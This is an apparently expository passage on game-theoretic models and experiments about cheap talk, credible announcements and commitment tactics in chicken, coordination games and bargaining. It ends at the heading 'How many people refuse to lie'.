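Schlag and Vida (2015), in *Believing when Credible*, formalized Farrell's remark about timing. In one version of their model, the speaker talks, and then both players choose. In the other, she chooses in secret, then talks, and then the listener chooses. They assume that the listener believes her whenever her incentives allow it and otherwise ignores her, which rules out babbling.

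If Artemis talks before choosing, announcing "stag" leads both to hunt stag and gives her 9, while announcing "rabbits" gives her 7. She would carry out either plan once Calliope believed it, so Calliope can trust her, and they hunt the stag. If Artemis has already gone after rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits, so she claims to be hunting stag. Calliope knows this and ignores her, so talk no longer helps them settle on the better outcome. The self-committing test is therefore the right one for a speaker who has not yet decided, and the self-signaling test is right for one who has. The model's predictions match the pattern Charness found.

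Schlag and Vida's analysis of chicken gives the best case for announcing firmness. A speaker who talks before choosing can be sure of getting her favourite outcome, because the listener believes her and yields, and she then prefers to stand firm. This result depends heavily on assuming that he believes her whenever he can. In the stag hunt, believing also benefits the listener, who ends up with 9 instead of 7, but in chicken it gives him 1, his worst payoff in any equilibrium. Schlag and Vida also consider a listener who can decide in advance which messages will count. Unless he expects to do just as badly without talk, he lets none count, and the speaker loses her advantage. They think a willingness to believe makes most sense between people who know each other, so the assumption fits two strangers in a dispute less well.

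In the model, talk has no effect in chicken if the speaker has already made her choice in secret. A negotiator who says she has already committed herself irrevocably, when the other side did not see her do it, is in this position. She would say the same thing even if she had not committed herself.

### When the would-be liar gains

Baliga and Morris approached the question through private information, which let them use a standard notion of equilibrium without adding a rule about which messages people believe. Two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90, and each firm earns 100 from its own investment if both invest and nothing otherwise. Each firm also receives a spillover x, which may be negative, whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. "I will invest" is always self-committing, because if the other firm invests, a firm does better by 10 if it invests too.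 The message is self-signaling only if x is zero or less, because when x is positive, a firm that plans not to invest still wants the other to invest.

Now suppose the first firm's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and that only it knows which. It will never invest at a cost of 110. Without talk, the second firm's expected payoff from investing is at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10, so neither firm invests.

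If x is −1, talk solves the problem. A low-cost firm reports its cost truthfully, both firms invest, and each gets 9. A high-cost firm also reports truthfully, because it would lose 1 if it persuaded the other to invest. If x is +1, joint investment would be worth 11 to each firm, but a high-cost firm would now gain 1 by claiming to have low costs. The second firm therefore cannot trust the claim, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium.

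Talk failed in the claim game because every speaker wanted the listener to concede. Baliga and Morris prove that it fails in the same way when the speaker also chooses an action, provided that the listener has only two possible actions and every type of speaker prefers the same one. Their earlier draft, *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty* (1998), states a similar result for two players whose preferences about each other's actions do not depend on their own type or plans. Chicken meets this condition, since each player wants the other to yield whether or not she plans to stand firm herself. Players who are privately more stubborn than others therefore cannot show it by talking.

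In the investment game, credibility depends only on the spillover to the high-cost firm. If x were negative for that firm and positive for everyone else, the low-cost firm could still make itself believed. The equivalent in chicken is how much the speaker gains from the listener yielding if she secretly plans to yield herself. With the payoffs above she gains 2, and her announcement of firmness would become believable only if she lost from it instead.

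## Laboratory tests of one-way announcements

If the self-signaling test is right, an announcement should work in the battle of the sexes and fail in chicken. Experimenters have paid people to play both games, letting one player announce a move before both choose.

### One voice or two in the battle of the sexes

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared a one-shot game without messages to three versions with them. In one, only one player could say which move he planned. In the other two, both players could, for either one round or three. Messages made players significantly more likely to reach an equilibrium, where they settled on one player's favourite or the other's. One-way messages worked best. Two-way messages produced more conflict, though a single round still helped somewhat and three rounds did better than one.

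Pat and Chris's game shows why an announcement from one player can be enough. Without talk, in the equilibrium that treats them alike, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet four times in nine, and each averages 0.67. If only Pat makes an announcement and Chris follows it, Pat gets 2 and Chris gets 1, so both do better.

Suppose both players can speak and, following an idea of Farrell's from 1987, they treat matching announcements as an agreement and otherwise choose as if nobody had spoken. If Chris insists on the fight with probability a, Pat expects 2(1 − a) + 0.67a from insisting on the opera and a + 0.67(1 − a) from offering to go to the fight. These are equal when a is 0.8. If each insists with that probability, their announcements match only 32 percent of the time, but they meet 62 percent of the time because they sometimes meet by chance after disagreeing.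 With three rounds of announcements they meet 67 percent of the time, but no number of rounds takes them beyond two-thirds, because each insists more often when there will be another chance to agree. These predicted rates put the four conditions in the same order as the experimental results.

Farrell and Rabin offer another reason why two-way talk was weak. They say the experiment's game only somewhat resembled Pat and Chris's, and that many players announced moves that were neither self-signaling nor self-committing, apparently hoping for an attractive outcome that was not an equilibrium. That game's payoffs may therefore explain some of the conflict.

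It also matters that the experimenters chose who would speak. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, argued that one-way messages do better where two people in identical positions have to do different things, because something has to distinguish them. A difference between the players can help even without a message. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, let one player choose between a certain payment and playing the game. In theory, a player who turns down the payment shows that she means to play for her favourite outcome. They found only limited support for that reasoning, and concluded that the offer also drew attention to one equilibrium because only one player had received it. Some of the success of one-way talk may also come from the experimenters having singled out one player. In an ordinary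 dispute, nobody chooses a speaker, and both sides can announce that they will stand firm.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication In Coordination Games*, tested a game where both players want the same outcome but one move is safer. Two-way messages always led to the better equilibrium, and one-way messages did not. In their other type of game, which included a cooperative move, one-way messages made the better equilibrium more common, while two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. So a single speaker can have an advantage even when both players want the same outcome.

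*Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) also found that players in a battle of the sexes experiment earned more with one-way talk than with two-way talk. Each player had some private information, and one or both could report it before playing. About 80 percent of reports were truthful. Players reported their private information, though, not what they would do.

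### Announcing firmness in chicken

Chicken is the harder test, and closer to a dispute over a price. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, had students at the University of Pittsburgh play ten rounds each of chicken, a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, with a new opponent in every round of a game. Each point was worth a 1 percent chance of winning a dollar. The payoffs in chicken were these, with the speaker's first:

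| | Listener yields | Listener stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker yields | 70, 70 | 50, 80 |
| Speaker stands firm | 80, 50 | 40, 40 |

In the message condition, from the second round on, the computer randomly picked one member of each pair, who had to announce one of the two moves. Players were told that the message was not binding. If the listener thinks she will stand firm with probability q, his expected payoff is 70 − 20q from yielding and 80 − 40q from standing firm, so he should yield when q is at least 0.5. She faces the same calculation about him.

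Speakers announced "firm" 148 times and stood firm in 64 of those cases, or 43 percent. Speakers who announced "yield" stood firm 38 percent of the time, so a listener learned very little from hearing "firm". Listeners yielded to only 30 percent of the "firm" announcements. They were right to resist, though by little more than a point, since 43 percent is below the threshold. The speakers who went back on their word were also right, because with 70 percent of listeners resisting, a speaker could expect 56 points from yielding and 52 from standing firm.

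Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, repeated the games with new students and gave listeners more information. In one condition, the listener saw the speaker's message and her move against a different player in the previous round. In another, he also saw her previous message, so he could tell whether she had lied. The table compares these two conditions with the earlier one. The last two rows are calculated from the reported frequencies, assuming the two players' choices after each message were independent.

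| | Message only | Message and last move | Message, last move and last message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers who announced "firm" | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| "Firm" carried out | 43% | 70% | 81% |
| "Yield" carried out | 62% | 75% | 81% |
| Listeners who yielded to "firm" | 30% | 63% | 68% |
| Listeners who yielded to "yield" | 62% | 57% | 65% |
| Speaker's average points after "firm" | 54.4 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
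| Speaker's average points after "yield" | 63.4 | 61.8 | 63.7 |

Announcing "firm" earned the speaker 9 points less than announcing "yield" in the earlier experiment, and just under 3 points more in the later one. Players in the earlier experiment averaged about 61 points when nobody could send messages. A speaker would have earned 80 if everyone had believed her.

The later figures show the opposite pattern, which is also consistent. Speakers who announced "firm" mostly did stand firm, so listeners did better to yield, and since most listeners yielded, speakers did better to stand firm. The payoffs were the same in both experiments, so they cannot explain why announcements were empty in one and mostly honest in the other. The obvious difference is that listeners in the later experiment could see something of the speaker's past, which gave her a reason to act as she had said. But no student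 took part in both experiments, and other differences between the two groups may have mattered.

Listeners in the later experiment yielded about as often whatever the speaker announced. When they saw the speaker's last move, they yielded to 63 percent of "firm" announcements and 57 percent of "yield" announcements, and when they also saw the last message, the gap was only 2 points. If a speaker announces "yield" and means it three times in four, the listener should stand firm and collect 80, but most did not. Duffy and Feltovich explain this by reciprocity, the tendency to treat people as one expects to be treated by them. In chicken, reciprocity conflicts with self-interest, because a selfish player does the opposite of what he expects from the other side. Reciprocity can also explain why listeners in the earlier experiment stood firm when they heard "firm" and yielded when they heard "yield".

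Listeners often resisted even speakers who had kept their word in the previous round. In the condition with the most information, speakers who had just announced "firm" and stood firm made the same announcement 165 times, and they stood firm again in 163 of those cases. Listeners resisted in 56 of the 165 cases, although yielding was worth about 50 points and resisting about 40. They may not have used the speaker's record, since Duffy and Feltovich could not show that listeners in any of the three games took the previous message into account. Or some may have been willing to lose a few points to avoid giving in.

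### Words against past moves

Duffy and Feltovich mainly asked whether listeners learn more from what a person says or from what she did last time. Their earlier experiment put the two in separate conditions. In Chicken, players' messages matched their next move 54 percent of the time, while their previous move matched it 67 percent of the time. In the stag hunt, where messages were self-signaling, messages matched the next move more often than previous moves did, 89 percent of the time compared with 80 percent.

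Showing listeners only past moves also led players to yield more often in chicken, in 63 percent of choices compared with 54 percent when players had no information about each other. Average payoffs rose significantly. Messages alone did not raise payoffs significantly, but exactly one player yielded in 53 percent of rounds with messages, compared with 47.5 percent without information. This increase was small compared with the effect of one-way messages in the battle of the sexes.

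When listeners saw both the speaker's message and the speaker's last move, the two predicted the next move about equally well. In chicken, messages under this condition were true 73 percent of the time, and speakers repeated their last move 68 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, speakers tended to do what they had just said. A speaker who announced "yield" after standing firm in the previous round was more likely to yield than one who announced "firm" after yielding. But listeners in chicken did not respond to this difference.

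### Players who reason a few steps ahead

The self-signaling test assumes that everyone works out what every kind of speaker would want to say, but real players may not reason that far. Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (2010) analyses announcements with a model of players who reason only a limited number of steps.

In a simple version, the most basic speaker ignores the other player, picks a move at random and announces it truthfully. A listener who reasons one step expects such a speaker, so he believes the announcement and plays his best reply to it. A speaker who reasons two steps expects that listener, so she announces the move that will bring her the most once he believes it, and she then has no reason to play anything else. She tells the truth if she would gain nothing by lying.

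In this model a listener believes an announcement because he has not asked who else would make it. That is the question on which the self-signaling test depends, so the two approaches disagree wherever a would-be liar would gain. Here is how they compare with the results:

| Game | Self-signaling test | Limited reasoning | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | Listener follows | Listener follows | One-way messages worked best of all the conditions |
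| Stag hunt in Pittsburgh | Listener follows | Listener follows | 226 of 231 listeners joined an announced stag hunt |
| Chicken | Message has no effect | Speaker announces "firm" and listener yields | Most speakers announced "yield", and listeners yielded to "firm" in 30 to 68 percent of cases |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Promise to cooperate has no effect | Speaker admits that she will not cooperate | Two-thirds of speakers promised to cooperate, and half of them did |

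The table's figures for the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma come from the earlier Pittsburgh experiment. Its stag hunt paid 55 points for playing safe whatever the other player did, so a player who meant to play safe gained nothing by lying, and both approaches predict success. Their predictions differ for Aumann's version of the stag hunt, where such a player gains a little by lying. Limited reasoning predicts that a single speaker will still announce the stag, hunt it and be believed. The students in Barcelona who wrote one-way messages behaved this way, so the model predicts behavior in that game better than the test does.

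The model does much worse in chicken. A listener who reasons at least one step should give the best reply to the move the speaker announces. In the earlier experiment, listeners did so in only 125 of 360 cases (35 percent). In the later one, they did so in 52 percent of cases when they saw the last move and in exactly 50 percent, the rate expected by chance, when they also saw the last message. The model can explain why some speakers announced "yield", since with these payoffs a speaker who expects a random reply earns 60 from either move. It cannot explain why so many listeners yielded in return.

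The self-signaling test does better in chicken but isn't exactly right either. It correctly predicts that announcing "firm" will gain the speaker little, but it doesn't explain why more than half of speakers announced "yield" in every condition, or why announcements in the later experiment were so often true. Credibility also didn't follow the order Duffy and Feltovich had expected. In the earlier experiment, speakers kept 51 percent of their promises to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which fail both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, but only 43 percent of their announcements of firmness in chicken, which pass the self-commitment test.

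Neither approach accounts for how the listener feels about the outcome, and the payoffs suggest why this might matter more in chicken. Chris gains by following Pat's announcement. But a listener in the Pittsburgh chicken game gets 50 by yielding to a firm speaker, while the equilibrium that treats both players alike gives each 60. Yielding leaves him worse off than if the speaker had been unable to make an announcement, and he may resent yielding even when it is his best reply.

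### Small stakes and open options

The stakes were low enough for listeners to indulge some pride, since resisting a firm speaker lost them only 10 points, or ten cents on average. If a collision paid nothing instead of 40 points, the listener should yield whenever he thought the chance of firmness was at least 1 in 6, and even the unreliable speakers of the earlier experiment would have been worth yielding to. But the same change would make speakers more afraid of standing firm, so these results don't show how people would behave when a collision means a strike or a lost sale.

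The players were also strangers who met once per game and typed one of two permitted messages. They could not explain themselves, make an offer or refuse to listen. Players in the Pittsburgh experiments could not stay silent, although according to Duffy and Feltovich few people do when an experiment allows it. There were also few independent observations, because people in the same session influenced each other. The earlier experiment had only four sessions of chicken with messages. With so few, even the gap between 30 and 62 percent in how often listeners yielded was not statistically significant.

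The most important limit of these experiments for commitment claims is that every message was about a plan. Players could say "I will stand firm" but could not claim, without proof, "I cannot yield". Such a claim would have been pointless anyway. Everyone in Pittsburgh had heard the instructions read aloud, so they knew that the speaker could still choose either move whatever she had announced. In the claim game's terms, the prior probability that she was bound was zero, and no message could have raised it. A test of "I cannot back down" needs at least some speakers for whom it is true.

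## Bargaining when some speakers really cannot back down

Economists who took up Schelling's idea built models in which some bargainers cannot back down from their demands and the other side can't tell which. A speaker who is free to back down can then bluff by imitating those who can't. In the claim game, bluffing helped her only if the listener was already at least 80 percent sure that she was bound, because he had to either give way completely or resist. If the two sides can also split the difference or wait, a much smaller share of bound speakers makes bluffing worthwhile.

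### Before anyone knows the cost of retreat

Crawford formalized the idea in 1982. In his model, two people simultaneously demand shares of a pie before either knows what backing down would cost. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, gives a simple version in which the pie is worth 1. If the demands total 1 or less, each person gets what she asked for and half of anything left over. If they total more, each privately learns her cost of backing down. With probability q, the cost exceeds the value of the whole pie, so she is bound by her demand. Otherwise it is zero and she is free to back down. Each then sticks to her demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing. If both accept, they share the disputed part equally.

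Making a demand in this model may bind the speaker, so it isn't cheap talk. But a speaker who turns out to be free can still hold to her demand, and her opponent cannot tell whether she is bound.

Suppose q is 0.2. If both demand half, each gets 0.5 for certain. Now suppose that she demands 0.6 while her opponent still demands 0.5. Each does best to give way when free, so she can expect the following:

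| | Probability | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| Both are free | 64% | 0.55 |
| Only she is bound | 16% | 0.60 |
| Only her opponent is bound | 16% | 0.50 |
| Both are bound | 4% | 0 |

Her average is 0.528, so the even split does not last. In one equilibrium both demand 0.6, but each averages only 0.48 because they lose the whole pie in 4 cases out of 100. Dutta proves that whenever q is below one-half, every equilibrium carries some chance of deadlock, which matches Crawford's result for a low q. Deadlock can occur in the model without mistakes or spite, because each bargainer takes a small risk of it for a better chance of a larger share.

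If q were 0.6, the same demand of 0.6 would average only 0.35 against an opponent who demanded half. An even split can then survive because demanding more is too risky. So some risk of deadlock is unavoidable when bargainers seldom get stuck, although deadlock is also less frequent.

In Crawford's model a bargainer either can retreat freely or can't retreat at all. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, lets each side claim a share that it can later give up at a cost, and both sides know these costs. Muthoo shows that a bargainer's share rises with her marginal cost of retreating, meaning the cost of giving up a little more. Suppose one side loses 2 for every unit by which she falls short of her claim, and the other loses 0.5. The shares are then in the ratio 1 + 2 to 1 + 0.5, so she gets two-thirds of the pie. Because the costs are known, neither side can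 bluff about them. They claim exactly two-thirds and one-third, so there is no deadlock and neither has to retreat.

Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model has much more conflict. Each negotiator can try to commit at a small cost, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. Both end up trying to commit to the whole pie, so conflict occurs whenever both attempts succeed, which happens with probability q squared. That is 9 percent of negotiations at q = 0.3 and 81 percent at q = 0.9.

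Each side does better by trying to commit when the other is trying too. Suppose that the two sides share equally when neither is committed, and ignore the small cost of trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.3, each side averages 0.455 when both try. A side that didn't try would average 0.35, because it would get nothing whenever its opponent succeeded. At q = 0.9, each averages only 0.095 when both try, but a side that didn't try would average 0.05. Both would do better if neither could commit, since each would then get 0.5. Miettinen and Perea conclude that incompatible attempts may be unavoidable if negotiators can make them only before the talks and can't be certain of success.

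Dutta objects to this model's assumption that a negotiator whose attempt to commit fails has to back down, whatever the other side does. Many things, such as a large penalty, can force a person to stick to a demand, but Dutta doubts that anything forces a person to retreat. A negotiator who is free to choose and expects her opponent to give way would rather insist.

Dutta also questions whether uncertain commitment generally leads to deadlock. Suppose that the cost of retreating can take any value in a range, and that both sides learn it almost exactly once their demands clash. If both face the same cost, deadlock disappears from every equilibrium. A higher demand now has a second drawback because it leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, which makes him more likely to hold firm. Dutta's later *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds a full bargaining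 model on this effect. In this model, bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, and demands change gradually in the equilibria with delay.

### Devices that seldom work

In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, publicly ruled out backing down on pensions and labor issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his "red lines", including the one on pension cuts, in return for an €86 billion rescue. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why a government would keep repeating such statements when most observers doubted it would stick to them.

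Tatur models a buyer and a seller who each propose a price and may try to commit to it. An attempt works only with a small probability ε, and the other side sees the attempt but not whether it worked. If the prices clash, a player whose attempt worked must insist on their price, while any other player can insist or compromise. If only one player insists, the two trade at that player's price. If both insist, there is no sale, and if both compromise, they trade at a price in between. Tatur offers several interpretations of ε. For example, breaking one's word might matter only in the rare event that someone important is watching, or a contract might usually contain a way out.

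When ε is small enough, both players attempt to commit in every equilibrium (Tatur considers only equilibria in which players don't randomize). As ε shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If the players are equally able to commit, equally good at haggling and indifferent to risk, this division is an even split.

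Suppose the item costs the seller nothing, the buyer values it at $100, and ε is 5 percent. In equilibrium, the seller proposes $52.50 and the buyer $47.50. About 90 percent of the time, both are free to back down and they settle at $50. The sale fails one time in 400. If the seller asked for $60 instead, a free buyer would give up too much by compromising, so he would insist on $47.50, and she would have to accept it whenever she was free. The attempts therefore stay modest, but they are worth making because each proposal sets one end of the range in which the compromise falls.

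Even when both sides' commitment devices are very unreliable, a difference in reliability matters a great deal. If the seller's attempts work three times in 1,000 and the buyer's once, Tatur's result gives the seller about three-quarters of the gain from the sale. A listener in this model knows that the speaker is almost certainly free to back down, but still compromises because he would lose more by insisting against the rare bound speaker than by making a small concession. Tsipras's red lines could have served this purpose if, as Tatur interprets them, he expected them to set the starting point for a compromise. The model does not establish that they improved the deal.

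### What waiting reveals

The models so far give each side one chance to back down, but in most disputes a negotiator can hold out today and concede next week. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study bargaining in which both sides can wait and each has a small chance of being stubborn. A stubborn bargainer always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and refuses anything less. The reason does not matter to the model, and could be a rule of thumb or a sincere belief that she deserves the share.

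A bargainer who can back down imitates one who cannot. Abreu and Gul show that if both sides can make offers frequently, revealing that one can back down amounts to accepting the other side's demand, since an opponent who may still be unable to back down has no reason to offer better terms. So each side holds out and hopes the other will give in first.

Suppose each side demands 0.7 of the pie, so whoever concedes gets 0.3. Both discount the future at a rate of 0.1, so a share loses about 10 percent of its value for each unit of time they wait. Each side has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn.

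A free bargainer who puts off conceding loses 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 per unit of time. If her opponent concedes first, she gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. She is indifferent between waiting and conceding if her opponent concedes at a rate λ for which 0.4λ = 0.03, so λ is 0.075. If he conceded faster than this, she would wait, and if he conceded more slowly, she would give in immediately. The same reasoning applies to him, so each concedes at a rate of 0.075. In general, when both demand a share α and discount at a rate r, the concession rate is

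λ = r(1 − α) / (2α − 1).

Only free bargainers concede, so their number runs down. The chance that a given side has not yet conceded at time t is e^(−0.075t). When this reaches 5 percent, everyone who is left is stubborn. That happens at t = −ln(0.05) / 0.075, or about 40 units of time. Until then, the listener's belief changes as follows:

| Time | Chance that neither side has conceded | Chance that a side still holding out is stubborn |
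|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 10 | 22% | 11% |
| 20 | 5% | 22% |
| 30 | 1% | 47% |
| 40 | 0.25% | 100% |

Free and stubborn bargainers both ask for 0.7, so the demand itself leaves the listener's belief that the speaker is stubborn at 5 percent. His belief rises only because free bargainers give in over time and stubborn ones don't. It reaches 80 percent, the level he needed in the claim game, after about 37 units of time. Few negotiations last that long, since half of them end within five.

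Sorting bargainers by delay wastes more than 0.4 of the pie on average. A free bargainer expects only 0.3, because conceding immediately is among her best choices, whereas an even split would give her 0.5. Almost all of the loss comes from late agreements, because permanent deadlock requires both sides to be stubborn, which happens once in 400 negotiations. Making stubbornness rarer does not help in this example. If only 1 percent of bargainers were stubborn, free ones would still expect 0.3, and it would take about 61 units of time instead of 40 to be sure that everyone still holding out was stubborn.

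A bargainer who is more likely to be stubborn has an advantage from the start. Suppose her chance of being stubborn is 10 percent and her opponent's is 5. If he conceded only gradually, she would seem certain to be stubborn while he could still be free, and he would then give in at once. She would therefore stop conceding shortly before that moment and wait for him to give in, so this could not be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both sides must seem certain to be stubborn at the same moment. A formula in Levin's lecture notes (2006), also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, implies that her opponent concedes immediately half the time. This raises her expected payoff as a free bargainer from 0.3 to 0.5, while his stays at 0.3.

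Asking for less can also help. If both have a 5 percent chance of being stubborn but she demands 0.6 and he still demands 0.7, he concedes immediately 53 percent of the time, and she expects to get 0.46. Her smaller demand leaves him more if he concedes, so he gains less by waiting for her to concede.

Abreu and Gul prove that if bargainers can choose among many demands that stubborn people are known to make, delay and waste disappear as the chance of stubbornness falls to zero. The shares then depend on patience. A bargainer who discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 gets two-thirds against one who discounts it at 0.2. Being three times as likely to be stuck was a large advantage in Tatur's model, but Tatur points out that it has no effect in the limit of a closely related model by Kambe. This is because waiting times depend on the logarithm of the chance of stubbornness, so when both chances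 are tiny, a slightly smaller demand makes up for the difference.

These results assume that stubborn bargainers truly accept nothing less than they demand. Abreu and Gul discuss one who would privately take 80 percent of the share she demands. If she demands 0.7, her opponent could offer 0.56. She would accept, while a bargainer who was free to back down and expected to do better by continuing would refuse, revealing that she was free. The offer would therefore separate the two kinds immediately. So when a speaker says that she cannot go below a figure, a slightly lower offer may test the claim faster than waiting, if even people who mean it would accept a little less.

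Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, connect holding out with the earlier models of commitment. In their model, commitments lapse at random, and a negotiator can then make a new one. Both sides begin with incompatible offers and agree once one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms.

### Binding commitments in the laboratory

Unlike the Pittsburgh experiments, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, gave people real power to commit. Pairs bargained over 12 euros in an ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a division and a responder has a minimum she will accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Theory predicts that a proposer who cares only about money will take everything, since the responder gains nothing by refusing.

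In one treatment, the responder could first commit to a minimum that both players saw and she could not revoke. This shifts the advantage to her. The proposer can get 2 euros without a deal, so the responder should commit to 10. In another treatment, both players could commit simultaneously, and the proposer has nothing to gain by committing. If the responder commits to 7, a proposer who waited can offer 7 and keep 5, while one who committed to 6 gets 2 because the two commitments are incompatible.

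When only responders could commit, they asked for little more than half of the pie. Their demands were significantly less aggressive than those of proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game, although both had the same incentives. When both sides could commit, responders stayed even closer to half, and proposers also committed to half, although they were predicted not to commit at all. The deadlock that Schelling feared did not occur. In the late rounds, players in both commitment treatments secured almost 100 percent of the available money, while those in the ordinary game still lost a significant amount to rejected offers.

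Chlaß and Miettinen consider several explanations and favor two. People may be reciprocating, as Duffy and Feltovich suggested for chicken, or they may object to one side having more opportunity than the other. Neither motive appears in the models above, so these models probably overstate how far people push when they can truly bind themselves. Every commitment in the experiment was visible and certain to hold, so the experiment does not test how listeners respond to uncertain claims. The players also had an obvious meeting point in an even split, which many real disputes lack.

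Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) that varied the strength of the commitment. Responders chose a minimum and a penalty for accepting less, and proposers saw both figures. Many responders chose penalties too small to hold them to their minimum, and proposers conceded more to those whose penalties were large enough.

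## Reluctance to lie as a source of partial belief

So far, free speakers in the claim game have bluffed whenever they might gain from it. But many people dislike saying what they know to be false, and a listener who knows this has some reason to believe a costless claim. The strength of that reason depends on how many speakers feel this dislike and how strongly.

### Speakers who never lie

Suppose that a share L of free speakers refuse to make a false claim. They stay silent, and the listener resists them and gets 5. All bound speakers say "I cannot back down", and so do the remaining free speakers. The bound speakers make up a share p of everyone, and the liars make up (1 − p)(1 − L), so after hearing the claim the listener's posterior is

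p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − L)).

The listener concedes if the probability that a speaker who claims to be bound really is bound is at least 0.8, so he can tolerate at most one liar for every four bound speakers. If p is the share of speakers who are bound and L is the share of free speakers who refuse to lie, then 1 − L can be at most p / (4(1 − p)). When p is 0.3, this limit is 0.107, so he concedes only if at least about 89 percent of free speakers refuse to lie. When p is 0.6, the limit is 0.375, so 62.5 percent is enough.

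If slightly too few free speakers refuse to lie, the claim raises the listener's belief that the speaker is bound without changing his choice. When p is 0.3 and 85 percent of free speakers refuse to lie, the claim raises that belief from 30 to 74 percent, and he still resists. If 90 percent refuse, his belief reaches 81 percent and he concedes to everyone who makes the claim. Bound speakers then get 5 instead of 0, liars also get 5, and honest free speakers get 1. The listener averages 3.52, barely more than the 3.5 he would get by resisting everyone, because he loses nearly as much by conceding to liars as he gains by avoiding collisions.

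### A price on every lie

Suppose that any free speaker can lie, but that lying lowers her payoff by k. A successful bluff raises her payoff from 1 to 5, before subtracting k, so if k is above 4 nobody lies and the listener can believe every claim. If k is below 4 and p is below 0.8, some but not all free speakers must lie. If none lied, the listener would concede to every claim, and a free speaker could gain 4 − k by making one. If all lied, his posterior would be p, he would resist, and each liar would lose k.

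In equilibrium, then, free speakers lie some of the time, which they will do only if lying and silence are equally good for them. Let c be the chance that the listener concedes after hearing the claim. A free speaker expects 1 + 4c − k from lying and 1 from silence, so

c = k/4.

The listener must also be willing to go either way, so his posterior has to be exactly 0.8. If free speakers lie with probability m, this means that p / (p + (1 − p)m) = 0.8, which gives

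m = p / (4(1 − p)).

This is the same limit as before, 10.7 percent when p is 0.3. It does not depend on k. A higher lying cost leaves free speakers lying exactly as often, but makes the listener concede more often:

| Lying cost k | Listener's belief after the claim | Chance that he concedes | Bound speaker's average payoff | Collisions when p is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 2.5% | 0.125 | 29% of meetings |
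| 1 | 80% | 25% | 1.25 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 2.5 | 15% |
| 3 | 80% | 75% | 3.75 | 7.5% |

As the cost of lying, k, approaches zero, the listener still thinks that four claims in five are true but almost never acts on them. Only bound speakers benefit from the cost of lying, since free speakers average 1 and the listener averages 3.5 whatever k is. In another equilibrium, everyone stays silent because the listener would take a claim as a sign that the speaker is free. That inference would be odd, since only a free speaker loses k by making the claim.

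The same reasoning applies when people differ in how much they mind lying. A free speaker lies if her own cost of lying is below 4c, so c rises until the share of free speakers who lie reaches the limit. When p is 0.3, the strength of the claim therefore depends on the scruples of the free speaker at about the 11th percentile, counting from the least scrupulous. If 15 percent of free speakers felt no discomfort about lying, the claim would have no effect, however much the other 85 percent hated it.

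If every payoff doubled while the speaker's dislike of lying stayed the same, the listener would concede half as often.

### Exaggerating by degrees

Claims about limits often state an amount, and a person may mind telling a large lie more than a small one. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model of the informed official and the minister by making larger lies more costly to the speaker. The cost may come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying accounts or an aversion to lying. Almost every speaker in the model exaggerates, yet the listener is not systematically deceived.

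Suppose, for example, that a house seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000, and that she gains a dollar for each dollar added to the buyer's estimate of it. Overstating her limit by $10,000 bothers her as much as losing $5,000 would, and a lie twice as large bothers her four times as much. If the buyer expects all sellers to add the same amount, each extra dollar she claims raises his estimate by a dollar. She therefore exaggerates until adding another dollar would bother her as much as losing one, which happens at $10,000. A seller with a limit of $150,000 says $160,000, and the buyer subtracts $10,000. If she told the truth, he would take her limit to be $140,000.

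Sellers near the bottom of the range exaggerate by less, and those near the top cannot exaggerate by the usual amount of about $10,000. A seller whose limit is $195,000 would have to claim $205,000, which the buyer knows is impossible. Sellers with limits above about $184,000 therefore all say $200,000, and a buyer who hears that figure can only assume the group's average limit of $192,000. If sellers were half as reluctant to lie, the usual exaggeration would be about $20,000, and the group claiming the maximum would start at about $168,000.

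Kartik proves that when there is a highest possible claim, speakers never reveal everything they know, however much they mind lying. The less they mind lying, the more of them make the highest claim. In an earlier model without a ceiling on claims, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) found that even a slight reluctance to lie allows speakers to reveal everything, because they can always exaggerate a little more.

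If speakers were not reluctant to lie, they would all make the strongest possible claim, "I cannot back down". When they are reluctant, some will settle for "it would be very hard for me to back down", and a listener may learn more from that than from the absolute claim.

### How many people refuse to lie

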